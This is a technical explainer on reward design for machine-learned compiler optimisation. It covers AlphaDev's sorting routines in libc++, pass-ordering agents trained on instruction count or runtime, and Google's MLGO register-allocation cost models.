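The 14-instruction program contains a loop. If the third number is already the largest, the processor executes 10 instructions; otherwise it repeats the loop and executes 20 in total. For three different numbers in random order, the average is about 17, so the program is shorter but does no less work. The loop also adds a hard-to-predict branch. The 15-instruction program has no branches, but it uses a lookup table and kinds of instruction that AlphaDev could not use. Ullrich and Hack confirmed that 17 instructions is the minimum with only `mov`, `cmp` and `cmov`.

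Neri also wrote a straightforward sort 3 in C++, which recent compilers turn into 18 instructions. In tests on an AMD and an Intel processor with two compilers, AlphaDev's 17-instruction program took 7% to 29% longer than Neri's.

Ullrich and Hack then generated all 5,602 of the shortest sort 3 programs and timed them on random inputs. The programs all have the same static and dynamic instruction counts, so a length reward cannot distinguish them, but their times ranged from 5.8 to 10.9 milliseconds. The fastest used eight `mov`s and six `cmov`s, while the slowest used six `mov`s and eight `cmov`s. AlphaDev's program had the same mix as the fastest but took 6.7 milliseconds, ranking 1,494th.

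Most of the programs were much closer together in speed. Judging by the published ranks, nearly two-thirds took between 6.6 and 7.1 milliseconds. This may explain how Mankowitz and colleagues found a correlation of 1.00 in a small sample, even though the best program of a given length can be much faster than a typical one.

For sort 4, Ullrich and Hack proved that AlphaDev's 28 instructions are the minimum for programs using the same three kinds of instruction. They found over 2.2 million programs of that length, too many to time, so they scored them with a simple model that considers the longest dependency chain and weights a `mov` at 1, a `cmp` at 2 and a `cmov` at 4. They then timed 4,000 programs with good scores. The best took 9.4 milliseconds, compared with 10.4 for AlphaDev's.

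The ranking also changed with the surrounding program. On its own, Neri's 18-instruction sort 3 came only 4,483rd but still beat the 15-instruction version. As part of a merge sort, the 15-instruction version came first, but by a margin too small to be significant.

### What happened in the C++ library

The researchers translated their sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5 programs into C++, and Gelmi (2022) submitted them to libc++, LLVM's C++ standard library, in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. For sort 5, they started from a 43-instruction program, one instruction longer than their shortest, because it led to more efficient C++.

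DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), reported gains of up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for those over 250,000 elements. The full results vary by processor and number type. Each figure below is the change in running time from the old library code.

| Numbers | Processor | 5 elements | 16 elements | 262,144 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
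| 32-bit integers | Intel Skylake | −71% | −9.1% | −1.0% |
| 32-bit integers | ARMv8 | −61% | −4.6% | −1.7% |
| 32-bit integers | AMD Zen 2 | −70% | −2.7% | Not significant |
| 64-bit integers | Intel Skylake | −71% | −6.0% | −1.3% |
| 64-bit integers | ARMv8 | −59% | −4.3% | −0.5% |
| 64-bit integers | AMD Zen 2 | −74% | −10.8% | −2.8% |
| Floating-point | Intel Skylake | −71% | +2.1% | +1.2% |
| Floating-point | ARMv8 | −59% | −3.8% | −1.6% |
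| Floating-point | AMD Zen 2 | −79% | −9.7% | −0.8% |

Most of the gain on tiny lists comes from removing the branches in the old routines, not from saving instructions. AlphaDev saved no instructions on sort 4, and LLVM's source code for it is five ordinary compare-and-swap steps. The new sort 4 still took 57% to 75% less time than the old version, about as large a cut as for sort 3, which does use the swap move. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branchless code and the swap move, but a programmer could have had most of the benefit by putting a standard sorting network into the library.

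On Skylake, sorting three, four or five floating-point numbers took 61% to 71% less time with the new library. But the library was 0.4% to 2.1% slower at five of the six sizes from 16 elements upwards, and at 64 elements there was no significant difference. Mankowitz and colleagues do not explain why the larger sorts, which use the faster small routines, slowed down. Their latency reward timed each small routine by itself, so it could not have reflected an effect that appears only inside a larger sort.

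The library uses the new code only for ordinary numbers stored side by side in memory and sorted with a standard comparison. It still uses the routines with branches to sort text, or when a program supplies its own comparison function.

The branchless routines remain in the library, though its developers have since reorganised them. LLVM's *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, a change from August 2024, merged the code that chooses between the two kinds of routine. A developer reversed the change in September because it had made some sorts slower, and another restored it in October. According to LLVM's change log, the change slowed sorting on small inputs but fixed an earlier slowdown on larger ones, and the developers judged it worthwhile overall.

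## What do agents that order compiler passes learn from instruction count?

Most agents that order compiler passes learn to make programs smaller, because they train on the static count of IR instructions, which measures code size rather than running time. The difference hardly mattered for AlphaDev's branch-free sorting routines, because the processor ran every instruction once. But compilers work on whole programs, where one instruction may run once and another a billion times. Several of the passes that save the most time also make the code longer.

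### One reward per pass

As in the earlier `mem2reg` example, the usual reward for a pass is the amount by which it lowers the metric. A greedy search tries every pass at each step, keeps the one with the highest reward, and stops when no single pass lowers the metric. Cummins and colleagues tested this search in CompilerGym, where it removed fewer instructions than the best of the other methods.

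Some passes only make later passes more effective, so looking one pass ahead isn't enough. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiler-R1*, build their training data from pairs of passes in which the second lowers the instruction count by itself, and lowers it further if the first has already run. If pass B alone takes a program from 100 instructions to 90, and A followed by B takes it to 80, then running A first removes ten more instructions, even if A doesn't lower the count when it runs.

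Passes that earn nothing are very common. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CompilerDream*, show a typical episode of 45 passes in which only eight changed the count, with the larger gains near the start. They smooth the reward so that the agent gets some feedback at most steps:

$$r'_t = 0.6\,r'_{t-1} + 0.4\,r_t$$

With smoothing, a reward of 10 arrives as 4, 2.4, 1.44 and so on, which still adds up to about 10. The agent produced smaller programs with smoothing than without it on all eight benchmark collections. But smoothing gives credit to the passes that come next rather than to the earlier pass that made the gain possible. The agent still has to work out from the total reward which earlier pass that was.

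### Speedups that add up

Instruction counts are easy to add and subtract. Speedups multiply, so a reward based on them needs a logarithm. Mammadli, Jannesari and Wolf (2020), in *Static Neural Compiler Optimization via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on measured runtime with a system called CORL. If $T_t$ is the program's runtime after $t$ passes, the reward for pass $t$ is

$$r_t = \ln \frac{T_{t-1}}{T_t}$$

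and over $n$ passes the intermediate runtimes cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t = \ln\frac{T_0}{T_1} + \ln\frac{T_1}{T_2} + \dots + \ln\frac{T_{n-1}}{T_n} = \ln\frac{T_0}{T_n}$$

Suppose a program takes 12 seconds to run, and three successive passes change that to 6, 8 and then 4 seconds. The reward for each pass is the natural logarithm of its speedup, so the rewards are 0.69, −0.29 and 0.69. They add up to 1.10, the natural logarithm of the overall speedup of 3.

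Adding up raw speedups would reward the agent for improving a program and then undoing the improvement. If one pass halves the runtime and the next doubles it, the speedups are 2 and 0.5, for a total of 2.5. Two passes that do nothing score 1 each, for a total of 2. If the reward is the logarithm of the speedup, both sequences total zero.

Rewards equal to the seconds saved would also add up to the total time saved, but long-running programs would then dominate training. With the natural logarithm, halving any program's runtime earns the same reward of 0.69.

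The sum is exact only if the agent values later rewards as highly as immediate ones, but most agents discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Mammadli and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9 when the agent chose among eight groups of passes, and to 0.5 when it had more options. At 0.5, a speedup that arrives five passes later counts for only 3% of its value, so it is hard for the agent to learn how useful a preparatory pass is.

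Because the rewards add up, a developer can also give the agent their sum at the end. *A Reinforcement Learning Environment for Automatic Code Optimization in the MLIR Compiler* (Bendib, Aouadj and Baghdadi, 2024) compares both approaches on MLIR, a compiler framework that many machine-learning systems use. One version of the agent ran the program after every transformation. The other received zero reward until the last step and ran the program only once. Both reached similar speedups, but the second trained much faster.

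The comparison used a single matrix multiplication, and the episodes contain at most seven transformations. In an episode of 45 passes, a single reward at the end would give far less information about which passes had helped.

### Why most agents train on the count

Instruction count takes almost no time to compute. In CompilerGym, computing one reward took an average of 0.4 milliseconds for IR instruction count, 98 for binary size and 614 for runtime. Cummins and colleagues trained their agents for 100,000 episodes of 45 passes, or 4.5 million rewards. At those average times, computing the rewards on one machine would take half an hour with instruction count, five days with binary size and 32 days with runtime. Computing the runtime reward only once, at the end of each episode, would cut the 32 days to about 17 hours.

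The count is also easy to learn from. Many of these agents receive the program as a list of 56 numbers, a format introduced by the earlier pass-ordering system *AutoPhase*. One of the 56 is the total number of instructions, so the agent can read its current score directly. Runtime, by contrast, depends on facts that the IR often doesn't contain, such as how much data the program will process. Mammadli and colleagues list unknown input size among the difficulties of their task.

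Instruction count is repeatable as long as the compiler is deterministic. Cummins and colleagues found an LLVM pass that sorted parts of the program by their memory addresses, so identical runs could produce different code. They removed the pass from CompilerGym.

Deng and colleagues say their method could in principle optimise execution time, but that they chose code size for scalability and stability. In their view, the state of the hardware and operating system biases timings in ways that repeated measurement cannot remove.

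A reward that is quick to compute also lets an agent train on many more programs. Deng and colleagues trained their agent on 110,240 programs. Mammadli and colleagues, who ran each version of a program between 20 and 1,000 times and took the median running time, had 109 programs, about 87 of them for training.

### Which passes the count rewards

Take the 1,000-round loop from earlier, with its static count of 5 and dynamic count of 5,000. Here is what three common optimisations would do to it:

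| Change | Static count | Dynamic count | Reward for static count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one instruction out of the loop because its result never changes | 5 | 4,001 | 0 |
| Unroll by four | 11 | 2,750 | −6 |
| Vectorise, with four numbers per instruction | 10 | 1,250 | −5 |

The vectorised version has ten instructions because a compiler that doesn't know the number of iterations keeps the original loop to handle any left over. A real compiler would add a few more instructions to choose between the two loops. Vectorising removes three-quarters of the executed instructions, but the agent loses 5 in reward. LLVM's `loop-reroll` pass turns an unrolled loop back into a short one. If it undid the unrolling here, the agent would earn 6.

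A policy trained on static instruction count generally learns to avoid unrolling, inlining and loop vectorisation except where they reduce the count. Inlining usually lowers the reward because it duplicates code, but inlining a function with only one caller can shorten the program. Vectorising straight-line code can also shorten it by replacing several instructions with one.

Rewards for instruction count and for speed both favour many other transformations. Deleting dead code shortens a program and may speed it up, and `mem2reg` removes instructions that make slow memory accesses. In one of Pan and colleagues' tests, a small language model chose passes that removed an average of 43% of the instructions from unoptimised functions. Programs that lose that much code in this way very probably run faster.

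Researchers usually judge these agents against `-Oz`, LLVM's setting for the smallest code, rather than against unoptimised code. `-Oz` already makes the easy savings, so the agent is left to find the last few per cent, where the two rewards are much more likely to conflict.

### Beating the compiler's own settings

The table gives the average results of the hour-long CompilerGym searches described earlier. Each figure is the compiler's result divided by the search's result, so a figure above 1 means the search did better. The compiler's result comes from `-Oz` for the two size targets and `-O3` for runtime.

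| Search method | IR instruction count | Binary size | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 1.053 | 1.267 | 1.059 |
| LaMCTS | 1.051 | 1.273 | 1.053 |
| Nevergrad | 1.083 | 1.318 | 1.093 |
| OpenTuner | 1.060 | 1.102 | 0.822 |
| Random search | 1.048 | 1.278 | 1.078 |

The choice of metric affects how search methods rank, as well as which passes work best. Random search was the worst method for instruction count but the second best for runtime. OpenTuner was second best for instruction count, but when it optimised for runtime, its programs took 22% longer to run than those compiled with `-O3`. Results also differ between the two size metrics. Nevergrad improved on `-Oz` by 8% in IR instruction count and by 32% in binary size in bytes.

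A trained policy, unlike a search, should work on programs it has never seen. Cummins and colleagues tested this by training four reinforcement learning algorithms on random C programs generated by Csmith, with the static instruction count as the reward. On new Csmith programs, three of the four beat `-Oz`. The best, a widely used algorithm called PPO, scored 1.245, which means about 20% fewer instructions than `-Oz`.

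The agents had learned to shrink Csmith programs, but they rarely matched `-Oz` on 13 other collections, most of them written by people. PPO beat `-Oz` on one collection with a score of 1.014, matched it on another at 1.000, and fell short on the remaining 11. The other three algorithms fell short on all 13. On programs from a different random generator, PPO's output was about ten times as large as that of `-Oz`.

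Training on real code doesn't always fix this. A PPO agent trained on GitHub programs scored 0.981 on other GitHub programs, worse than the 0.995 of an agent trained on code from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

Deng and colleagues also found that training on generated programs did not improve results on real code, or even worsened them, so they used human solutions to programming contests instead. Their agent, CompilerDream, is trained mostly on a world model, a neural network that predicts the effect of each pass, so it needs far fewer calls to the compiler. Each reward is the reduction in instruction count as a fraction of the reduction that `-Oz` achieves, so a total of 1 matches `-Oz`. The table compares average results, again relative to `-Oz`.

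| Test programs | PPO, trained on Csmith | PPO, trained on contest solutions | CompilerDream |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAS | 0.906 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| cBench | 0.964 | 1.010 | 1.036 |
| CHStone | 1.014 | 1.071 | 1.094 |
| Linux | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| MiBench | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.006 |
| NPB | 0.923 | 1.071 | 1.108 |
| OpenCV | 0.945 | 1.082 | 1.092 |
| TensorFlow | 0.933 | 1.010 | 1.032 |

The first column comes from Cummins and colleagues and the other two from Deng and colleagues. The test programs and training budgets differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, the gain PPO got from better training programs seems larger than the further gain from the world model.

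Pan and colleagues trained a language model to order compiler passes, first on 800 worked examples and then by reinforcement learning on about 19,000 episodes. The model can call one tool that counts instructions and another that searches for a better sequence of passes. Its reward is a fixed 1.5 for following the required procedure, plus an amount proportional to the share of instructions removed from the unoptimised program. The researchers compared against the unoptimised program rather than `-Oz` because this gives a denser and more consistent signal.

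The largest model, with seven billion parameters, produced an average of 8.46% fewer IR instructions than `-Oz`, in 26 seconds per program. OpenTuner achieved a reduction of 6.09% in 200 seconds. The model's average covers seven collections of programs. Its reduction was 22% on one of them, the NPB scientific programs, and averaged 6.1% on the other six.

The three-billion-parameter model sometimes used the search tool without first running the required check. It followed the procedure on only 46% of programs, compared with 83% for the smallest model, yet it removed more instructions, partly because of the search tool.

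Pan and colleagues describe the purpose of choosing passes as better program performance, but their results are all instruction counts.

### What agents do when the reward is time

*AutoPhase* (2020) describes agents that choose passes for high-level synthesis, which turns a program into a circuit design, and are rewarded based on simulated clock cycles. Simulation suits this task better than ordinary compilation because the simulator can follow the compiler's circuit design, but can only approximate a commercial processor. The paper reports a 28% improvement over `-O3` on nine real benchmarks. A cycle count can reward loop unrolling, because copies of the loop's body can run side by side in a circuit, but it doesn't measure the chip area the copies occupy.

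When Cummins and colleagues rebuilt the *AutoPhase* setup in CompilerGym, they kept its program features and most of its passes but used instruction count as the reward. Their disappointing results on real programs are therefore weak evidence of how an agent that trains on cycles would perform.

CORL's agent chose among eight groups of passes taken from LLVM's `-O3` pipeline. Mammadli and colleagues list its choices for the 20 programs on which it did best and worst. In 13 of them, it used the group that contains both of LLVM's vectorisers. That group contains other passes too, but its frequent use suggests that a runtime reward doesn't steer an agent away from vectorisation as an instruction-count reward would.

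On the programs it had trained on, the agent produced code that ran 2.24 times as fast as unoptimised code on average, compared with 2.17 times for `-O3`. On new programs, the figures were 2.38 for the agent and 2.67 for `-O3`, so the agent's versions took about 12% longer to run. Its best result on a new program was 1.32 times as fast as `-O3`, and its worst was half as fast.

When Mammadli and colleagues let their agent choose among 42 individual passes, nearly six days of exploration brought no visible improvement on new programs. They blame their small, uniform training set. Runtime was the right thing to measure, but measuring it is slow, which may have left them with too few programs for the policy to generalise.

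Bendib and colleagues had more success on a narrower task. Their agent optimises single operations from neural networks. It can reorder loops, split them into smaller blocks, run them in parallel or vectorise them. Several of these changes tend to add code, so a reward based on static instruction count would penalise many of the agent's most useful actions.

When the reward was measured speedup, the agent made some matrix multiplications and convolutions run over 9,500 times as fast as the unoptimised code. Across 67 operations, its code was on average 1.39 times as fast as TensorFlow's, although its pooling operations were about four times slower. Slow candidates were holding up training, so the researchers stopped any that took more than ten times as long as the original and gave the agent a fixed penalty.

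### Does a policy trained on counts make programs faster?

There is surprisingly little direct evidence. Ganai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Target-independent XLA optimization using Reinforcement Learning*, trained on a count and then timed the results. XLA is a compiler for machine-learning programs, which it represents as graphs of operations on arrays. The agent chose among 53 passes, and its reward at each step was the negative of the scaled operation count. (This is the count itself and not the change in it, so the agent earns more by reaching a low count early.)

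On programs that train the language model GPT-2, the agent's reduction in operations was 13.3% larger than that of XLA's default passes. If the default passes cut a graph from 1,000 operations to 600, for example, the agent would cut it to 547, which is only 9% fewer than 600.

Training on instruction count made the programs slightly faster. On an Amazon server, they ran 1.029 times as fast on average and 1.064 times as fast at best. Ganai and colleagues had expected a modest gain because their reward contained no information about how long each operation takes on the target machine. An operation that adds two short lists counts the same as one that multiplies two enormous matrices.

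In another experiment, the agent also received a bonus whenever a pass reduced the number of floating-point operations, with double weight for expensive functions such as exponentials. This helped it find graphs with fewer operations. But the bonus took a form that, by a theorem the paper cites, leaves the best policy unchanged. Such a bonus can help an agent learn faster, but it can't turn a policy that minimises instruction count into one that minimises time.

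The result probably overstates how well instruction count works as a proxy for running time. XLA's passes at this stage mostly simplify algebra, and removing an unnecessary operation seldom makes a program slower. LLVM's passes include unrolling and loop vectorisation, which can reduce running time while increasing the instruction count.

For LLVM, Cummins and colleagues, Deng and colleagues and Pan and colleagues report no running times for the programs produced by their agents trained on instruction count. The nearest evidence is the idempotent-slices experiment described earlier, in which a transformation that shrank programs left their average speed unchanged. The cBench programs in CompilerGym already come with inputs for timing, so it would be easy to compile them with a policy trained on instruction count and compare their running times with those under `-Oz` and `-O3`.

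### Rewarding size and speed together

If code size and speed both matter, an agent's reward can include both. In *POSET-RL*, Jain, Andaluri and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reorder the passes in `-Oz` for smaller and faster code. They tried grouping the passes by hand and with a graph of how they depend on one another. The graph-based version beat `-Oz` by 6.19% in size and 11.99% in execution time on the SPEC 2017 benchmarks.

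This is good evidence that `-Oz` leaves room to improve size and speed at once. But the 11.99% runtime improvement is relative to `-Oz`, which gives up speed to save space, so it doesn't show that the programs were faster than those from `-O3`.

Sadr and Alidoost Nia (2026), in *MileStone*, add energy consumption. They point out that aggressive unrolling or vectorisation can cut execution time while increasing code size and power use. Their agent receives nothing until the end of the episode, and then

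$$r_T = -\frac{\mu}{q}\,\text{size} - \beta\,|E_{\text{target}} - E| - (1-\mu)\,\text{time}$$

where $E$ is the program's energy use, $\mu$ sets the balance between size and time, and $q$ brings the two onto a similar scale. A neural network predicts the size, time and energy, so the agent can train without running every candidate.

The weights determine how much extra size a saving in time offsets. With $q = 500$, as in Sadr and Alidoost Nia's experiments, saving one unit of time offsets 4,500 extra units of size at $\mu = 0.1$, 500 at $\mu = 0.5$ and 56 at $\mu = 0.9$. A higher $\mu$ should therefore give smaller, slower programs. But they report that programs at $\mu = 0.9$ were often faster and larger than those at $\mu = 0.1$. They don't explain this, so it is hard to say what the weight did in practice.

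The energy term penalises any distance from the target, including using less energy than the user allowed. With a target of 5 joules, a program that uses 2 loses as much reward as one that uses 8. A developer working on a battery-powered device would more likely want to penalise only the excess.

At the same energy use, the programs reportedly took roughly 15% to 45% less time than those compiled with `-O3`. Compared with an adapted version of Jain and colleagues' agent, the reported savings were 9% on one program and 8% on another. These results come from only three test programs, all from the same benchmark suite as the training programs.

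## How do production compilers reward speed without running the program?

Google's MLGO project has trained heuristics for a production compiler, mostly without timing the compiled programs. LLVM's *Machine Learning* documentation lists two heuristics that a learned policy can replace. One inlines functions to reduce code size. The other affects speed by deciding which values to evict from registers.

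### Why MLGO started with size

Trofin and colleagues began in 2021 with inlining for size, which is easier to measure than speed. They expected a reward based on benchmark runs to be hard to scale, and preferred to avoid them when optimising for speed. In the lecture *ML Guided Optimizations (‘MLGO’)*, Trofin adds that the benchmarks would have to resemble the production workload and run on isolated hardware. The measurements would also have to be precise, because gains of 0.5% to 1% matter a lot to Google.

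The ideal reward for each inlining decision depends on machine code that doesn't exist yet. Trofin and colleagues therefore let the compiler finish a whole module (roughly, one source file plus functions imported from others) before giving the policy a single reward. This reward was the module's size without inlining minus its size with inlining. A module can contain tens of thousands of calls, so the policy learns very little about any one decision and needs more training data.

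The two training methods were PPO, which also did best in CompilerGym, and evolution strategies, which makes random changes to the network's parameters, compiles with each altered version, and moves the parameters towards the versions that scored well. PPO cut code size by 4.95% relative to `-Oz` after about 12 hours. Evolution strategies needed over 20 times as much computation to produce a policy of similar quality, but reached 5.94% with a larger network. That many trials are practical when each one only requires a compilation.

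Even this reward was a proxy for the size of the finished program, because it measured modules one at a time, before the linker joined them. Marinov, Agarwal and Trofin (2024) point out in *Offline Imitation Learning from Multiple Baselines with Applications to Compiler Optimization* that the module sizes need not add up to the size of the final binary. For example, if two modules contain the same function, the linker may keep only one copy, so deleting the function from one module can leave the binary the same size.

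Marinov and colleagues switched off some optimisations in their experiments to reduce this mismatch. They then measured both the sum of module sizes and the final binary size on Chrome for Android, a binary of about 213 MB. Their new policies beat the earlier PPO policy on both measures, so the proxy was a reliable guide in this case.

### A score for register allocation

A program often has more values in use than the processor has registers. When every register is full and another value needs one, LLVM can evict a value, store it in memory and load it again later. If the evicted value is easy to recompute, such as a constant, LLVM can recompute it instead of storing it. MLGO's second policy chooses which value to evict.

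The reward comes from a formula in LLVM's *RegAllocScore.cpp*, and a lower score is better:

$$\text{score} = \sum_b f_b\,(4L_b + S_b + 0.2\,C_b + 0.2\,R_b + E_b)$$

Here $f_b$ is how often basic block $b$ runs per call of its function. $L_b$, $S_b$ and $C_b$ are the numbers of loads, stores and copies in the block, and $R_b$ and $E_b$ are the numbers of fast and slow recomputations. An instruction that both loads and stores counts as one of each. The frequencies come from a profile, a record of which code ran most often in an earlier run. The program therefore has to run to produce the profile, but it doesn't have to run again for each candidate policy.

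Suppose a function contains the 1,000-round loop from earlier and is one register short. The compiler might have three options:

| Value to evict | Added to program text | Added when run | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that the loop reads every round | 1 store, 1 load | 1 store, 1,000 loads | 4,001 |
| A constant that the loop uses every round | 1 cheap recomputation | 1,000 cheap recomputations | 200 |
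| One that the program next needs after the loop | 1 store, 1 load | 1 store, 1 load | 5 |

The static instruction count would rank recomputing the constant first and the other two options equal. The dynamic count would rank the right option first but rate the other two as almost equally bad. The score ranks all three sensibly because it accounts for how often each instruction runs and roughly how long it takes.

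The score still doesn't account for when each result is needed. In the version of the loop that adds numbers to a running total, each addition takes four cycles and has to wait for the one before. If the evicted value is another value that the loop reads, the processor can load it during the wait, which adds almost no time. If the evicted value is the running total itself, the store and load join the dependency chain and the loop takes about twice as long. Yet the score rises by nearly the same amount in both cases, 4,001 in one and 5,000 in the other.

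Policies trained this way nevertheless made real programs faster. Brevdo, Li and colleagues reported in *MLGO Regalloc* (2021) that selected Google datacentre applications handled 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. The compiler had already optimised these applications using profiles and ThinLTO, a method of optimising across modules. Trofin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the improvement had lasted for months after deployment.

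### An inaccurate score and a useful policy

To test how well the formula predicts speed, Grossman (2023), in *Cost Modelling for Register Allocation and Beyond*, compiled small benchmark programs with randomised eviction decisions, scored each version with the formula, and timed it.

The formula correctly predicted whether a version would be faster or slower than a reference about 50% to 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was around zero. Tau is the share of pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so zero means the formula ordered pairs no better than chance. Fitting new weights greatly improved the results on the programs used for fitting, but the improvement did not carry over to other programs.

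Yet Grossman noted that a policy trained on this formula was running in Google Search. Shah (2024), in *Better Performance Models for MLGO Training*, likewise described the formula as generally inaccurate but said it "works fairly well" for register allocation. Neither explains how an inaccurate formula can work well enough to use, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

Random evictions may be a harder test of the formula than training is. Many of them probably change the running time only slightly, so cache behaviour and code layout can easily outweigh the effects the formula measures. This would be the same problem that lowered the correlation between instruction count and time among versions of one program. A trained policy changes many decisions in a consistent direction, such as keeping loads out of busy loops, and the formula may be much more accurate for changes of that kind.

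Averaging may help too. If the formula is right 55% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority result of 1,000 comparisons will be right about 99.9% of the time. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a formula that leaves out cache misses will repeat the same mistake. Averaging also can't help where the formula is right only half the time.

Google also measured the policy on real applications, and would presumably not have deployed one that slowed them down. The formula may have produced several policies, with production tests picking out a good one. But that only works if training produces good policies in the first place, and gains on several applications are unlikely to be luck. The formula is therefore probably more accurate for the changes a policy learns to make than for random ones. Grossman's test could check this directly by timing the successive policies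 from one training run instead of random decisions. (How hard a search can push on an inaccurate score is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

Trofin correctly argues in the lecture that a reward needs to predict only the trend accurately, not the absolute value. The formula still falls short by that standard, because it does poorly on direction and ranking, which are both measures of trend.

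### Predicting the time of a basic block

A more detailed approach is to predict how many cycles each basic block takes. Abel and Reineke (2021), in *uiCA*, describe the usual target, which is the average number of cycles per repetition when the processor runs the same block over and over. As a baseline, they wrote a one-line model for Intel's Skylake processors:

$$\text{cycles} = \max\left(\frac{i}{4}, \frac{r}{2}, w\right)$$

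for a block that contains $i$ instructions, reads memory $r$ times and writes to it $w$ times. Skylake can decode four instructions, make two reads and make one write per cycle, so the slowest of the three sets the pace. A block of eight instructions with two reads and one write should take two cycles. One more load makes it 2.25 cycles, a much smaller penalty than the 4 points in LLVM's score.

This model's average error was 17%, compared with 28% for llvm-mca, which is far more complicated. Abel and Reineke then built uiCA, a detailed simulator of Intel's processors, working out many undocumented features by experiment. Its predictions are usually within 1% of measurements. Such detail matters because small differences in how code runs can have large effects on speed. One very short block took 3.44 cycles per repetition when they copied it out many times in a row, but one cycle as a loop.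 The loop needs an extra instruction, but it let the processor reuse instructions it had already decoded.

Building a model like this for every new processor takes a lot of expert work. *GRANITE* (Sýkora, Phothilimthana and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a neural network on measured blocks. It represents each block as a graph, with nodes for instructions and values and edges showing which instruction uses which value. The network passes information along the edges, predicts each instruction's contribution to the block's running time, and adds up the contributions. Its average error of 6.9% was higher than uiCA's, but the method works for any processor with enough measured blocks.

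Google keeps its learned models of this kind in a project called Gematria. A developer explains in LLVM's *[GSoC 2024] Better performance models for MLGO training* that they are only cost models and don't change any compiler decisions themselves. To turn one into a reward, a tool has to combine the predictions for all the blocks in a program. D’Almeida, in *Llvm-cm*, presents a tool that does this using block frequencies from a profile:

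$$\text{predicted time} = \sum_b f_b\,c_b$$

where $c_b$ is the predicted number of cycles for block $b$. This has the same form as the register allocation score, with a predicted time in place of the fixed weights. D'Almeida had first planned to bring uiCA into LLVM, but it needed frequent updates to its instruction data, and there were licensing problems.

In Grossman's 2023 test, block models cut the prediction error by up to half compared with the formula and predicted the direction of a change more often, but they ranked the versions about as poorly as the formula did. The tools that Abel and Reineke compared had higher tau values, between 0.74 and 0.85, and even the one-line model reached 0.77, but those figures come from ranking unrelated blocks, which can differ greatly in length. A reward has to rank versions of the same program, as with the instruction counts for Python.

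More training data improves the predictions for single blocks. Grossman (2024), in *How expensive is it?*, collected about 1.5 billion blocks, compared with at most about 1.5 million in earlier datasets. In the initial results, the average error on an AMD processor fell from 14.3% with one million training blocks to 4.7% with ten million and adjusted training settings. To make the measurements easier to check, these experiments left out every instruction that might load or store, including the loads and stores that a poor register allocation adds.

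### Cache misses and wrong predictions

Block models generally assume ideal conditions. Abel and Reineke list the assumptions, including that there are no cache misses, branch mispredictions or interrupts. They regard checking whether these assumptions hold as a separate problem.

These assumptions don't hold for Google's servers. Trofin says in the lecture that neither the data these programs use nor the code that a typical request passes through fits in the cache. According to the LLVM project description, unmodelled cache misses and mispredictions can make an estimate wrong by orders of magnitude.

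This may matter less for comparing two register allocations than for predicting a running time. The program's own data will cause about the same number of cache misses under either allocation, and evicted values usually sit in a small, busy area of memory that stays in the fastest cache. Much of the error should therefore cancel, but not all of it. A processor waiting for main memory can often execute a few extra loads in the meantime, and the model would count time for those loads even though they add none to the real running time.

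Shah tried to add the missing information by counting cache misses and multiplying by a fixed cost per miss. This worked reasonably well within one known type of memory access, but the cost per miss varied too much between types. For example, a program that follows a chain of pointers can't start the next load until the current one finishes, whereas a program that reads a list in order can have many loads in progress at once. Shah then proposed giving a GRANITE-style network the miss counts for each instruction so that it could learn the cost in context. This would be difficult because the network would need a huge collection of blocks with realistic miss counts. A workshop agenda from LLVM (2025) includes a talk on the same problem, so the work was still going on that October.

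### Replaying a recorded run

A block frequency is also only a total. It doesn't show which block ran after which, so a model that uses it can't tell how the end of one block overlaps with the start of the next. Grossman (2025), in *Accurate Runtime Performance Estimation for Predictably Training ML Guided Register Eviction Policies*, keeps the order by recording one complete run and reusing it for every candidate policy:

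1. A tool called DynamoRIO runs the program once and records each instruction it executes.
2. A map of where each block starts turns this record into a sequence of blocks, such as A, B, B, B, C.
3. The training system finds the smallest set of modules that contains every function in the recording, and compiles them with the candidate policy.
4. It goes through the recorded sequence and replaces each block with the newly compiled version. This gives the instructions that the new program would have executed on the same input.
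5. A processor model such as llvm-mca estimates how many cycles those instructions take. The reward is the predicted speedup over the baseline.

The replacement works only if every compilation has the same blocks and the same jumps between them. If a pass duplicated block B, for example, the recording wouldn't show which copy should run. Grossman found that turning off three passes, and one option of a fourth, removed all such differences. These passes seemed to have little to do with register allocation, but the policy is trained in a slightly different compiler from the one that uses it.

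The rebuilt runs were missing about 0.5% of the original instructions. Grossman compared predicted with measured speedups for `opt`, the LLVM program that runs optimisation passes, and considered the model validated and predictive, although its predictions were off by a large, constant and still unexplained amount. A constant offset doesn't change how policies rank, so it shouldn't disturb training, but it can mislead anyone who takes the predictions literally. If every prediction were two percentage points too high, a policy with a predicted speedup of 1.5% would make the program 0.5% slower.

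The method's first training run used about 800 modules and 1,600 processor threads and took about seven days, equivalent to some 31 years on a single thread. The recording contained only about 10 million instructions, which a real processor executes in a few milliseconds. Simulating them is slower than running them, but the simulation can produce the same result every time, even on a shared and busy machine. Timing such a short run on real hardware would probably be too noisy to detect a difference of half a per cent.

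The resulting policy made `opt` 0.5% faster in real measurements, even though the compiler had already optimised it with ThinLTO and two kinds of profile. Grossman later made training much faster, for instance by compiling only the functions that involve register decisions, which cut compilation from three or four minutes to between five and ten seconds.

A newer policy, trained on a single workload, gave these results on Google's internal applications:

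| Application | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Search application 1, setup 1 | Queries per second | +0.32% ± 0.088% |
| Search application 1, setup 1 | Processor cycles | −0.75% ± 0.198% |
| Search application 1, setup 2 | Processor cycles | −0.46% ± 0.268% |
| Search application 2 | Round-trip latency | −0.64% ± 0.372% |

Every change is an improvement larger than its error margin, but the margins are wide. The saving in setup 2 could be between about 0.2% and 0.7%.

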